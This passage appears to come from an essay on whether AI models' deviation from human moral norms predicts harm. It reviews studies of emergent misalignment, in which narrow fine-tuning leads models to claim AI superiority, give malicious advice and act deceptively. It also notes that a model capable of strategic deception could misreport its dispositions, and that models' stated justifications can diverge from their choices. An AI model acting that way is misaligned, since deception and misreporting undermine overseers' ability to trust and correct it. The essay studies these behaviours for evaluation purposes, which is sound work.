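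Examining a model's reasons can reveal weaknesses that its verdicts don't show. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, scored models' moral reasoning on five dimensions. Several models did worse than people at distinguishing the morally relevant features of a case from irrelevant details. But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that frontier models can list most of the considerations that people do. When models wrote guides for assessing moral analyses of particular cases, they included 83% to 89% of the considerations in guides written by people, and at least 2.26 times as many distinct considerations overall.

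A model that can list what people care about can write a conventional justification for a verdict it reached in some other way, which makes comparing its reasons with human reasons less informative. A distance formula would also count any additional considerations the model raises as deviations, even if they were good ones that people had overlooked.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) provides direct evidence that models' justifications and choices can also diverge. It rated both on a scale of moral development, where the middle stages appeal to social approval and law and the highest ones to general principles. Some models consistently gave high-stage justifications but chose actions that better fitted the middle stages. The mismatch was largest in mid-tier models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, and smallest in large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1. An evaluator who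 relied on the justifications would have overestimated how principled the mid-tier models' choices were.

Asking a model to reason before it answers does not reliably make its conduct match its stated values either. When Rakshit and colleagues had four models write out their reasoning before giving advice, three of them gave advice that matched their stated values less closely. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.453 to 0.415, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 0.477 to 0.498. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but took no position on them in its advice.

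Even if a model reported its reasons accurately, comparing them with human reasons could miss harmful values. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) points out that existing methods for scoring moral reasoning still use human answers as the standard. Respondents who judge mothers more harshly than fathers can supply reasons for doing so, and a model with the same prejudice could give the same reasons. Comparing reasons also can't help with questions about shutdown or oversight that people have never been asked.

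Comparing reasons is still useful because a model may state a bad reason openly. Evaluators should investigate a bad reason, but a good one does not prove that the value is harmless. Changing the case is a more reliable way to find out what a verdict depends on. The evaluator could describe the lie about the brakes twice, once with a risk of a lawsuit and once without, and then have the model answer a customer's email about the brakes under both conditions. If the model told the truth only when the dealer could be sued, its conduct would reveal the harmful value even if it had always cited the customer's safety as its reason.

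## Whether deviation predicts harmful behaviour

A deviation score that misses some harmful values and flags some harmless ones could still be useful if models that deviate more also tend to behave worse. Premise 4 of the argument, that harmful values are more common among large deviations than among small ones, predicts that they do. Some researchers have tested the connection between values and behavior by changing how a model is trained and seeing what else changes. Others have measured the values of many existing models and compared them with the models' scores on safety tests. Both groups found connections, but their results are only indirect evidence about premise 4, because the researchers measured particular values, or how far a model had moved from its own earlier answers, rather than how far it was from surveyed people.

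### Narrow training that makes a model malicious

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples, usually to teach it a particular skill or style. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code without telling the user, can also change its behaviour on unrelated topics. According to *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned models claimed that AI is superior to humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Evaluators can use it to examine premise 4 by questioning the same model before and after it becomes harmful.

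In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in each of three sizes, one on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and the other on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effects by fine-tuning each copy again on the same questions or tasks with correct answers or secure code. To measure harmfulness, they gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice, and kept the most harmful of ten responses to each.

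The models also completed a moral foundations questionnaire, rating how well 36 statements described their opinions. Vaugrante and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. Negative scores mean a model leaned towards the side of each moral foundation that the original model favored, and positive scores mean it leaned towards the opposite side, such as harm instead of care. The last column of the table shows the absolute difference between each average score and the original models' average.

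| Models | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Moral foundations score | Shift from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | −0.30 | 0.13 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | −0.12 | 0.05 |

Training on wrong trivia made the models much more harmful and reversed their average answers on a moral questionnaire, with an especially strong effect on care. Training on insecure code also made the models more harmful, but its effects on the questionnaire answers were weaker and inconsistent. On average, the code-trained models moved further towards the side that the original models already favored, so an evaluator who looked only for reversed answers would have missed them. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that the code training induced less misalignment. They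 also note that some questionnaire items are ambiguous and that the code-trained models often gave random or irrelevant answers, including code.

The size of the shift predicted harmfulness better than its direction did. Ranking the four fine-tuned groups by how far they moved from the original models gives the same order as ranking them by harmfulness. This is some support for premise 4, but the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. The averages also combine six moral foundations and three model sizes, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Most importantly, the shift is measured from the original models' answers, not from people's. Kirgis found that models' moral judgments already differ from Americans', so a model could move away from its original answers and towards people's.

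Direct questions about harm were more informative. Vaugrante and colleagues asked the models to choose between harmful and harmless options, such as reducing harm or accepting it if it served their goals. The models trained on wrong trivia chose the harmful option about 92% of the time, those trained on insecure code about 19%, and the original models essentially never. Across all 15 models, the correlation between these choices and measured harmfulness was 0.90. This test needs no reference population, although Vaugrante and colleagues warn that a model capable of strategic deception could misreport its dispositions.

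### Training on unpopular tastes

Wrong answers and insecure code are themselves harmful, so those models may have generalized from examples of harm. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on unpopular but harmless opinions. Woodruff had noticed that misaligned models, including ones trained on lies and on medical disinformation, tended to prefer art, music and atmospheres that are widely considered unappealing. To test whether such tastes could also cause misalignment, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on open-ended questions about taste, each answered with an unpopular preference. An average of 15.9% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned on the evaluations from the original emergent misalignment research.

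Woodruff then varied the training data to find the cause of the misalignment. Popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, caused notably less of it. Unpopular preferences still caused it when the answers expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model. Woodruff concludes that the preferences caused misalignment because they were unpopular.

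One possible explanation is that language models learn from text in which people who defy one convention also defy others. A commenter on Woodruff's note suggested that the training data might evoke an edgy character who names a bad band to get a reaction and would also say something shocking about Hitler. If models connect different kinds of nonconformity, an unusual answer about music could be evidence of harmful behavior elsewhere, which would support premise 4 even for deviations that are harmless in themselves.

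However, the experiment doesn't fully separate unpopularity from other features of the preferences. Woodruff drew on tastes that misaligned models had expressed, and these tastes may be more closely associated with malicious characters than other unpopular tastes are. In addition, language models rather than surveyed people judged which preferences were unpopular.

Another reader asked whether the fine-tuned model was giving evil answers or merely unpopular ones, and proposed testing it on topics where the unpopular answer is more helpful. For example, when asked for its unpopular opinions, Claude Sonnet 4 had said that "follow your passion" is bad career advice. A fine-tuned model that still said this would be favoring unpopular answers, while one that started recommending that people follow their passion would be favoring unhelpful ones. A third commenter replied that the standard evaluations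 include requests for advice and count objectively harmful advice as misaligned, and gave an example from similar research of unsafe instructions for clearing a jammed gun. At least some misaligned answers in such evaluations are therefore harmful, not just unpopular.

### Harmless training that weakens safety

Gupta and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on any sufficiently unfamiliar material might weaken a model's earlier safety training. Neural networks can lose old abilities when they learn something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If safety training can be lost in the same way, the new material could cause misalignment even if it is harmless and expresses no unpopular opinion.

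To test this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 5,000 exchanges about unpopular tastes. They fine-tuned another copy on 200 ordinary, correct answers that mentioned excrement, such as manure or medical stool samples. Each model then gave 150 responses to each of eight questions. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, scored each response from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. Gupta and colleagues counted a response as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

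After training on the aesthetic data, 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9%) were misaligned, compared with 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on the excrement data. Gupta and colleagues compare these rates with the 4.0% that earlier researchers found after training on explicitly misaligned code. They treat their results as a baseline for harmless changes in training data, and think a study of emergent misalignment should find a higher rate before attributing its results to a specific mechanism.

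The excrement result suggests that a model can become misaligned without learning unpopular opinions, but it doesn't explain why popular preferences caused less misalignment than unpopular ones in Woodruff's experiment. Perhaps the popular preferences were closer to what the model would have said anyway, so training on them changed it less. Researchers could test this by choosing popular and unpopular answers to which the original model assigns equally low probability. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not distinguish between weakened safety training, lost abilities and a malicious persona.

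The misalignment rates also depend heavily on how evaluators score the answers. Gupta and colleagues got rates from 3.7% to 12.9% for the same responses from the model trained on unpopular tastes, depending on the judge and on whether scores exactly at the threshold counted. The difference between their 5.9% and Woodruff's 15.9% therefore can't show how much of Woodruff's effect came from unpopularity, especially since the two studies used different models.

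### Predicting safety from measured values

Fine-tuning experiments show what can make a model harmful, but models already in use may differ in safety for other reasons. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether measured values predicted differences in safety among 17 models. They measured values with questionnaires, an existing test called ValueBench, and a new method that analyzed the models' free-form responses. In the new method, one language model broke each response into short statements of opinion, and another judged which values each statement supported or opposed.

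The researchers then trained a classifier to predict which of two models scored better on SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 56.7% of the time with questionnaire answers, 67.8% with ValueBench and 85.6% with values from free-form responses. These are each method's best results across several theories of values, and they varied considerably with how the researchers divided the data. The weak questionnaire result is still a problem for deviation scores, because most of them rely on the same kind of answer.

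*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* used the same method with values chosen to suit language models. Its researchers measured 33 models under 21 different prompts and grouped the values they found into five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. If x₁ to x₅ are a model's scores on these factors, its predicted safety is a weighted sum:

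s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

The classifier learns the weights w₁ to w₅ from pairs of models whose relative safety is known. It converts the difference between two models' sums into a probability that model A is safer than model B:

P(A is safer than B) = exp(s_A) / [exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)]

Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 81% and 74% for two versions of Schwartz's human values. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality raised predicted safety, while risk-taking and self-competence lowered it.

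These accuracies may overstate how well values predict behavior in new situations. In both studies, the researchers inferred the models' values from responses to the safety benchmark's own prompts. A refusal to help with a crime earns a model credit for safety and may also count as an expression of social responsibility. The classifier could then be predicting the safety score partly from the behavior that determined it.

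Chiu and colleagues compared their dilemma-based rankings of 16 values with public scores on HarmBench, which measures whether models resist attempts to get help with misuse such as cybercrime, biological weapons and misinformation. The dilemmas included none of these kinds of misuse. Across 28 models, six values had statistically significant correlations with the HarmBench score, where a higher score means safer behavior.

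| Value | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

With 16 values tested at the usual 5% significance threshold, about one would pass by chance even if none were related to safety, so six is more than chance would normally produce. But the correlations are moderate, and many of the 28 models belong to the same families, so they provide less evidence than 28 unrelated models would.

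The result for care shows that an admirable value can be associated with worse behavior. In the dilemmas, actions that expressed care were 1.69 times as likely as other actions to involve deception and 1.98 times as likely to violate privacy. Chiu and colleagues suggest that caring for someone can involve telling white lies or meddling in private decisions. These ratios are weaker evidence than the HarmBench correlations because the same language model labeled both the values and the risks of each action. For example, an action labeled truthful is unlikely to be labeled deceptive too.

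### Why direction can predict when distance cannot

The classifiers and correlations all depend on which values a model favors, but a plain distance discards that information. As a simplified example, suppose that only responsibility and risk-taking affect safety, with weights of 1 and −1, and that people score 0.5 on both. A model's safety score is then its responsibility minus its risk-taking, and its deviation is the straight-line distance between its two scores and people's.

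| | Responsibility | Risk-taking | Distance from people | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Model C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0 |

Models A and B are equally far from people, but A is safer than people and B is more dangerous. Model C is the furthest away, yet it is exactly as safe as people because its greater responsibility offsets its greater willingness to take risks. The weighted sum separates the three models, while judging them by distance would make C the most suspect.

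Distance could still predict harm if nearly all models that departed from people's values did so in B's direction, or if people's values were so close to the safest possible combination that moving away in any direction made a model more dangerous. But if departures like A's were as common and as large as departures like B's, distance and safety would not be correlated.

The result may therefore depend on which models an evaluator compares. Many commercial models judge violations of care and fairness more harshly than people do, so the most deviant of them might also be the most careful. Adding models deliberately trained to be malicious could reverse the correlation, even with the same formula and reference population.

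Weighted directions also have limits, because the classifier needs models with known safety scores to learn its weights, and weights learned from one kind of harm may not suit another. For example, Care correlates negatively with HarmBench, but a more caring model wouldn't necessarily give worse support to a grieving user. An evaluator facing a new type of harm might have no suitable weights, and could use distance instead if the conditions for it seemed likely to hold.

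### Training models towards particular values

Correlations across models can't establish that a value causes safe or harmful behavior, because developers who train a model to respect privacy probably also train it to refuse dangerous requests. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained values into models directly. They took existing pairs of responses to the same request and used a language model to identify the values in each response. For each of 15 values, they selected pairs in which only one response expressed it, then trained eight open models to prefer that response. They chose this method over supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), which Choi and colleagues (2025) had used to study how instilling Schwartz's values affects safety.

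Arora and colleagues then gave the models 500 harmful instructions, with a standing instruction to express their trained value. Models trained to express empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often than the original models, while those trained to express deception or violence refused less often. Creativity reduced refusals even more than deception or violence did.

Few people would consider creativity an unusual or sinister value, so this result is hard to explain by deviation. But the comparison with violence is uneven, because the researchers had 30,779 pairs for creativity and only 637 for violence. The models trained towards violence expressed it in about 3% of their responses to a separate set of prompts. These models may have remained safer because they barely learned the value. The finding that creativity lowers refusals does not depend on this comparison.

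Values that improve one kind of behavior can also worsen another. Training towards any of the 15 values made models more validating and sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Arora and colleagues also describe research by Ibrahim and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to be warmer and more empathetic. Those models became more sycophantic and made more mistakes on factual questions, including medical ones. A model trained this way might give moral answers that most people approve of while giving patients less accurate medical information.

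### An experiment on distance itself

To test premise 4 directly, researchers would need to compare models' answers to moral questions with those of a reference population, and then measure the same models' conduct in tasks that resemble the questions. For example, the survey could ask about the car dealer's lie about faulty brakes, and the matching task could be to answer the customer's email. Reviewers who had not seen the survey results would judge whether the model's conduct wronged or injured anyone.

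The researchers could then group the answers by how far they are from people's answers and calculate the share of each group that led to harmful conduct. If premise 4 is correct, that share should rise with distance. The measured rates would also replace the invented ones in the base-rate calculation, at least for the questions and models tested.

A second analysis could test whether harmful behaviour is better predicted by a model's distance from human moral norms or by a weighted direction of deviation. Researchers would fit the weights on some model families and test both predictors on others, so that a predictor could not score well just by detecting a developer's style. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 independent models. With only 28, a correlation would have to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant.

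Researchers could investigate what causes harmful behaviour by fine-tuning copies of one model on four sets of opinions: popular and harmless, unpopular and harmless, popular and harmful, and unpopular and harmful. They would survey people to find out which opinions were popular, and separately assess who would be injured or wronged to decide which were harmful. The popular and harmful set could include the prejudice against mothers who leave work early. All four sets would also have to be equally probable under the original model. Otherwise, one set could change the model more than the others just because it was less familiar.

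If only the two unpopular sets made the model behave worse in unrelated tasks, unpopularity itself would be a cause of harmful behavior, as Woodruff concluded. If only the two harmful sets did, the opinions' content would matter rather than their popularity. If all four did to a similar degree, the result would favor Gupta and colleagues' explanation that unfamiliar training weakens safety regardless of the opinions it contains.

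## When the prevailing norm is mistaken

If the reference population is wrong, a model can get a high deviation score for being right. American opinion on marriage between Black and white people is an unusually clear case. When Gallup first asked about such marriages in 1958, 4% of respondents approved and 94% disapproved (Carroll, *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages*, 2007). In 2021, 94% approved (Gallup, *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*, 2021).

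### A judge who never changes

A judge who always approved of these marriages would have a deviation, |m − h|, of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 in 1958 and 1 − 0.94 = 0.06 in 2021. The table also includes a judge who never approves.

| Year | Public approval | Judge who always approves | Judge who never approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1968 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1991 | 48% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
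| 1997 | 64% | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 2021 | 94% | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The approving judge's score fell by 0.90 although the judge never changed. The score was high in 1958 because the public was wrong, and an evaluator who relied on it would have flagged the judge who was right. Gallup updated the racial terms in its question over the decades, but new wording could hardly explain a rise of 90 percentage points.

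It takes a moral argument to show that the public was wrong about interracial marriage in 1958 and not in 2021, because polls only measure opinion. The argument is that the earlier norm kept adults from marrying the partners they had chosen, and those marriages wronged nobody. The Supreme Court legalized interracial marriage nationwide in 1967, but a year later only 20% of the public approved of it, so the official standard contradicted public opinion, as it did with the German driving rules.

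In 1958, 94% of Americans disapproved of interracial marriage, and in 2021, 94% approved. Strong agreement within one country is therefore a poor guide to which deviations are dangerous. An evaluator in 1968 could have seen a warning that the norm might be mistaken in the responses of Black Americans, 56% of whom approved, compared with 17% of white Americans.

### Whether such errors continue

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that present societies are probably making comparable mistakes without knowing it. By a moral catastrophe he means wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale and the responsibility of many people. Slavery qualifies because the blame extended beyond slave-owners to those who bought what slaves produced. One of his two arguments is inductive:

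1. Nearly every past society committed grave wrongs that many of its members sincerely thought were right.
2. Our position is much like theirs.

Therefore, we probably have serious moral blind spots too.

A critic of premise 1 could say that most wrongdoers knew better and only pretended to believe they were right. Williams, who notes that he is not a historian, accepts that some were cynics but finds it hard to believe that so many crusaders, colonizers and slave-owners were faking their pride in what they did.

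One objection to premise 2 is that societies learn from earlier mistakes. John Danaher, in *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), considers this premise the more vulnerable one, though he thinks it would be arrogant to assume that our moral knowledge is complete. Williams replies that the Romans could have made the same objection. They were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they still kept slaves and crucified people. He adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. These arguments make it likely that present morality contains errors, but they are weaker evidence that the remaining errors are catastrophic.

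His other argument is about probability:

1. A society can go catastrophically wrong in many independent ways.
2. Each of these errors has at least a small chance of being real.

Therefore, the chance that at least one is real is high.

Williams imagines someone who is 95% confident that each of 15 separate things, such as the high American incarceration rate, is not a catastrophe. The chance of being right about all 15 is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance that at least one is a catastrophe.

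Premise 1 matters to this result because errors may not be independent. If a single underlying fact settled all 15 questions, the chance of a catastrophe could be as low as 5%. But Williams points out that many errors are mutually exclusive, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. This raises the chance of a catastrophe, which would reach 75% if no two of the 15 errors could occur together.

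The result is also sensitive to the 5% in premise 2. If each error has a 1% chance, the combined chance falls to 14%. Williams expects a full list to be much longer and some of the chances to be much higher. A hundred independent errors at 1% each would give 63%, but a critic could reply that many items on such a long list would be too minor to count as catastrophes.

Even if Williams is right, his argument does not show that any particular unusual answer is correct. In his example, each of the 15 practices has only a 5% chance of involving catastrophic wrongdoing, so a model that condemned one at random as a catastrophe would be wrong 95% of the time.

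### The case of farmed animals

Williams looks for wrongs comparable to victimizing about a million people a year, and one of his candidates is the slaughter of about 100 million pigs a year in the United States. If a pig is one hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this slaughter would be as bad as killing 1 million people a year. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, a blog post that takes its title from Williams, treats the way farms produce nearly all meat as an actual catastrophe.

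Defenders of meat-eating can reject both assumptions. Nobody knows how to measure consciousness in hundredths, and the wrongness of killing may also depend on abilities that pigs lack, such as making long-term plans or recognizing obligations to others. If rights begin at some threshold, the slaughter violates no rights if pigs fall below it, but 100 million rights to life a year if they are above it, as Williams considers possible. Someone could also hold that farmers owe animals much better lives but may still kill them for food. Ending the practice would have drawbacks too. Williams estimates that half a million meat-processing workers would need to retrain.

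A model that condemned ordinary pig farming would probably disagree sharply with the average person in a country where most people eat pork. If a test flagged the model for this deviation, calling the flag a false alarm would mean taking a side in the dispute about how to treat animals.

### Acting well against one's own principles

People can act against a mistaken norm that they still accept. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses an episode in Mark Twain's novel about a boy from slave-owning Missouri. Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck becomes convinced that he is robbing a woman who never harmed him, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two men hunting runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck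 lies and says the man is white, but he believes that he has acted weakly and wickedly.

Bennett distinguishes a person's morality, the principles they sincerely accept, from sympathy, which is any kind of fellow feeling. In this episode, all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in, and only his feelings oppose it. Other philosophers have questioned whether Twain's text supports the lessons Bennett draws from it, but a person's principles and sympathies can conflict whether or not Huck's did.

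A moral survey would miss what is good about Huck. If asked whether someone should report an escaped slave, he would say yes, like his neighbors, and his deviation score would be near zero. He behaves better than his answer, unlike some of the models discussed earlier, which gave acceptable answers and then behaved worse.

Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised his men for carrying out mass killings while remaining "decent fellows". He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to inner conflict, but he followed his principles. An evaluator who rewarded consistency between stated values and conduct would therefore rate Himmler above Huck.

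Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always override principle. A mother who keeps her sick, frightened child away from the doctor out of sympathy may be wrong. Nobody knows whether anything in a language model corresponds to sympathy. But evaluators can test whether a model spares people even when its stated principles require sacrificing them, and they should not assume that such an inconsistency is a fault.

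### If there are no moral facts

Williams addresses his argument to moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Someone who thinks there are only moral attitudes might conclude that the public of 1958 differed from the public of 2021 but was not mistaken.

Bennett shows how criticism is possible without that kind of truth. By a "bad morality" he means one whose principles he deeply disapproves of, and he does not claim he can prove his own is better. He also cannot call any of his own principles bad, because accepting a principle means not thinking it bad. But he is sure his morality could change in ways he would later be glad of, so he tries to keep it open to revision. Experience can force such changes. The poet Wilfred Owen entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, but he became a near-pacifist because of what he saw, and he called it a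 lie that dying for one's country is sweet and fitting.

A majority can be mistaken by its own standards. A survey respondent in 1958 may have believed that adults should choose their own partners, but made an exception for interracial couples only because of false beliefs about those couples' children. Correcting those beliefs would have removed the reason for the exception.

Gallup's figures show that many people changed their minds about interracial marriage. Americans aged 50 or over in 2021 were at least 20 in 1991, when no more than 64% of any age group approved. By 2021, 91% of them approved. Unless immigration or differences in lifespan account for the gap, at least a quarter of them came to approve as adults. They may have changed their minds through reflection, though some may only have adopted the view that had become respectable.

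Internal criticism would fail against a majority whose cruel attitudes were consistent, well informed and stable under reflection. Someone who denied moral facts could still condemn those attitudes but could not say that the majority was wrong by its own standards.

### The case for deferring to shared norms

Developers may have good reason to make models follow shared norms even if some of those norms are wrong. Williams quotes Aristotle's remark that there are many ways to fail and only one to succeed. The judge who approved in 1958 held a better view than the public, but most ways of disagreeing about how to treat people, such as accepting theft or approving of cruelty to children, would have been worse than the norm.

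Claims to moral insight are also hard to check. The weather refutes a bad forecast within days, but no comparable event would refute a model's claim that most people are wrong about pigs. An impressive argument is not enough to establish such a claim either. Bennett describes how Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century theologian, defended eternal damnation. Edwards argued that a punishment should be as bad as the crime and that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad, so infinite punishment is exactly right. Bennett considers this morality worse than Himmler's. A language model could produce an equally orderly argument for a terrible conclusion.

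A widely used model's mistakes are hard to reverse, because it could repeat one in millions of conversations before anyone noticed. In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher warns that moral revolutionaries have often seized power and led their societies into disaster, and that values written into constitutions are partly a protection against this. But a model that accepts a mistaken norm repeats it just as widely, so scale is a reason for caution about every judgment a model spreads, including the majority's.

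### Flagging or correcting

The case for deference is a stronger reason to flag an unusual answer than to train the model to agree with the public. Suppose evaluators flag 20 departures from shared norms, of which 19 are mistakes and one is an insight. Retraining the model on all 20 would remove the insight along with the mistakes. That might be worthwhile if the mistakes were dangerous and the insight minor, but not if the insight concerned a wrong on the scale that Williams describes. Investigating first takes time, but it gives evaluators a chance to keep the insight. They would have to ask whom the unusual value would injure, because reviewers in 1958 who asked only whether they agreed with the value would have repeated the public's error.

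Developers can more easily defend correcting a model without a long investigation when it approves of something like torture, because waiting could get someone badly hurt and the norm against torture is among the least likely to be mistaken. In other cases, developers could give a correction an expiry date. Williams recommends this for laws, which would lapse unless people who had lived under them chose to renew them. He criticizes the constitutional amendment that banned alcohol in the United States because it bound later legislators who would know more about the ban's effects.

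Developers could also restrict what a model does while leaving it free to say that it disagrees. Huck's case shows the drawback. A model in his position that deferred completely would have handed Jim over. If it were allowed to refuse to take part but not to deceive, it would not have reported Jim, but it could not have told Huck's lie, and its silence might have led the men to search the raft.

### Controlling the values of the future

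If people learn some of their values from AI systems, correcting those systems towards present norms can also influence what later generations believe. The economist Robin Hanson objects to the fear behind such efforts. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes people's readiness to treat AIs as an alien "other" partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Overcoming Bias), he argues that anyone who thinks AIs are far less aligned with us than our human descendants must also think those descendants are far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations, even if culture starts changing much faster. He asks how sure people are of that difference.

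In an essay series on otherness and control, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides Hanson's case into a claim about AIs and a claim about people. The first is that AIs will be more like us than many people fear, because developers will design them for human roles and laws will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks this claim needs more support. A system trained to be useful in a human economy may not have human values, and laws may not bind AIs that hold most of the power. He also thinks it is reasonable to fear some differences. For example, if a man differs from others in that he likes to murder people, it is reasonable to keep power from him.

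Carlsmith takes more seriously Hanson's claim that human values will drift far from ours even without AI. Hanson argues that competition, chance and new technology have changed values more than rational reflection has, and he points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make our values more like theirs. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad to have the values they ended up with, and even beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be. He asks instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that our values differ from theirs. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

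But if reason had little to do with the change, the Greeks might find our values horrifying even after reflection, and we might feel the same about our descendants' values. Carlsmith observes that this would be a reason to exert more control over the future, though he remains uneasy about doing so. He adds that people can guide future values without locking in today's, by leaving room for progress they would endorse on reflection. By that test, an evaluator in 1958 should not have trained every model to disapprove of interracial marriage, since many people who disapproved later changed their minds.

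### Measuring from people's reflective judgments

Based on Carlsmith's test, an evaluator could instead measure a model's distance from what people would judge if they were well informed, consistent and had time to reflect. If *h\** is the share of people who would then approve, the deviation is |m − h\*|. If 90% of the 1958 public would have approved after reflection, the approving judge would have scored 0.10 instead of 0.96.

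The 90% figure is invented, and the main difficulty is finding the real one. An evaluator who shared the prejudice of 1958 would probably have guessed a low figure. Researchers can approximate reflection by giving respondents relevant facts, pointing out inconsistencies and letting them revise their answers, which the Moral Machine let people do with sliders.

An idealized standard also assumes that reflection makes people's values more alike. In his next essay, Carlsmith calls such robust convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". A person's values partly conflict, and how they resolve the conflicts may depend on where they start. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who argues that moral theories agree about ordinary cases, such as stealing from the poor, because people built the theories to fit those cases, but diverge in extreme ones. Utilitarians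 who want to maximize happiness might fill the universe with bliss, while those who want only to minimize suffering might prefer it empty. If reflection left a population evenly split, the idealized standard would favor neither side.

Reflection might still lead people to agree on ordinary questions, such as whom adults may marry. But if they reflected as Edwards did, they could agree on something cruel.

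### Learning from nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to model moral change from historical records. They worry about value lock-in, in which AI systems learn the biases of their time and reinforce those biases in their users. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the text of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The 18 models stand in for the people of their times. The researchers used 5,104 questions to represent each model's values as a list of 19 numbers.

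Qiu and colleagues then defined three tasks for a method of training AI systems: keeping up with people's values as they change, anticipating later values, and helping values progress when people and the AI system influence each other. In the third task, they simulated the system's influence by training the stand-in for people on the system's output. A similar influence in real life could distort deviation scores, because a popular model's score would fall if people adopted its views, even if those views were wrong.

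In the prediction task, a trained system scores higher for resembling later centuries. For each century, the researchers measure the system's closest match with that century or any later one, then add up the results. A close match with the last century can therefore raise every term of the sum, compared with only a few for an early century.

Some of the methods they tested retrain the system on each century's preferences, while others project past changes forward. Gallup's polls on interracial marriage show that a simple projection can work well for decades and then fail. Approval rose from 4% in 1958 to 20% in 1968, or 1.6 points a year. Continuing that line gives 36% for 1978, which is what Gallup found. It gives 66% for 1997, close to the actual 64%, but 105% for 2021, which is impossible.

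Projection did not consistently help in *ProgressGym*. When training used a reward model, the best score on the prediction task was 29.5 with projection and 23.3 without it. When training used no reward model, the best score was 31.3 with projection and 31.7 without it. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also report that the historical models reflect past values only to a limited extent and that the texts lack cultural diversity. More than 99% of the documents are in English, and few come from people who could not write or publish.

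Qiu and colleagues' scoring treats closeness to later values as progress, although they say they make no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. A system that correctly anticipated a moral decline would therefore earn points for it. Predicting what people will come to think does not show that they will be right. Century-long steps are also coarse, since opinion on interracial marriage reversed in 63 years.

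Newer comparisons, such as those by Kirgis and Libovický, still use fixed sets of human answers. When a question has been polled over time, evaluators could also report which way opinion has been moving. A model that approved of interracial marriage in 1968 would have been 0.80 away from the public, but in the direction the public had moved since 1958. That would have been a reason to examine the norm as well as the model.

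## When populations disagree

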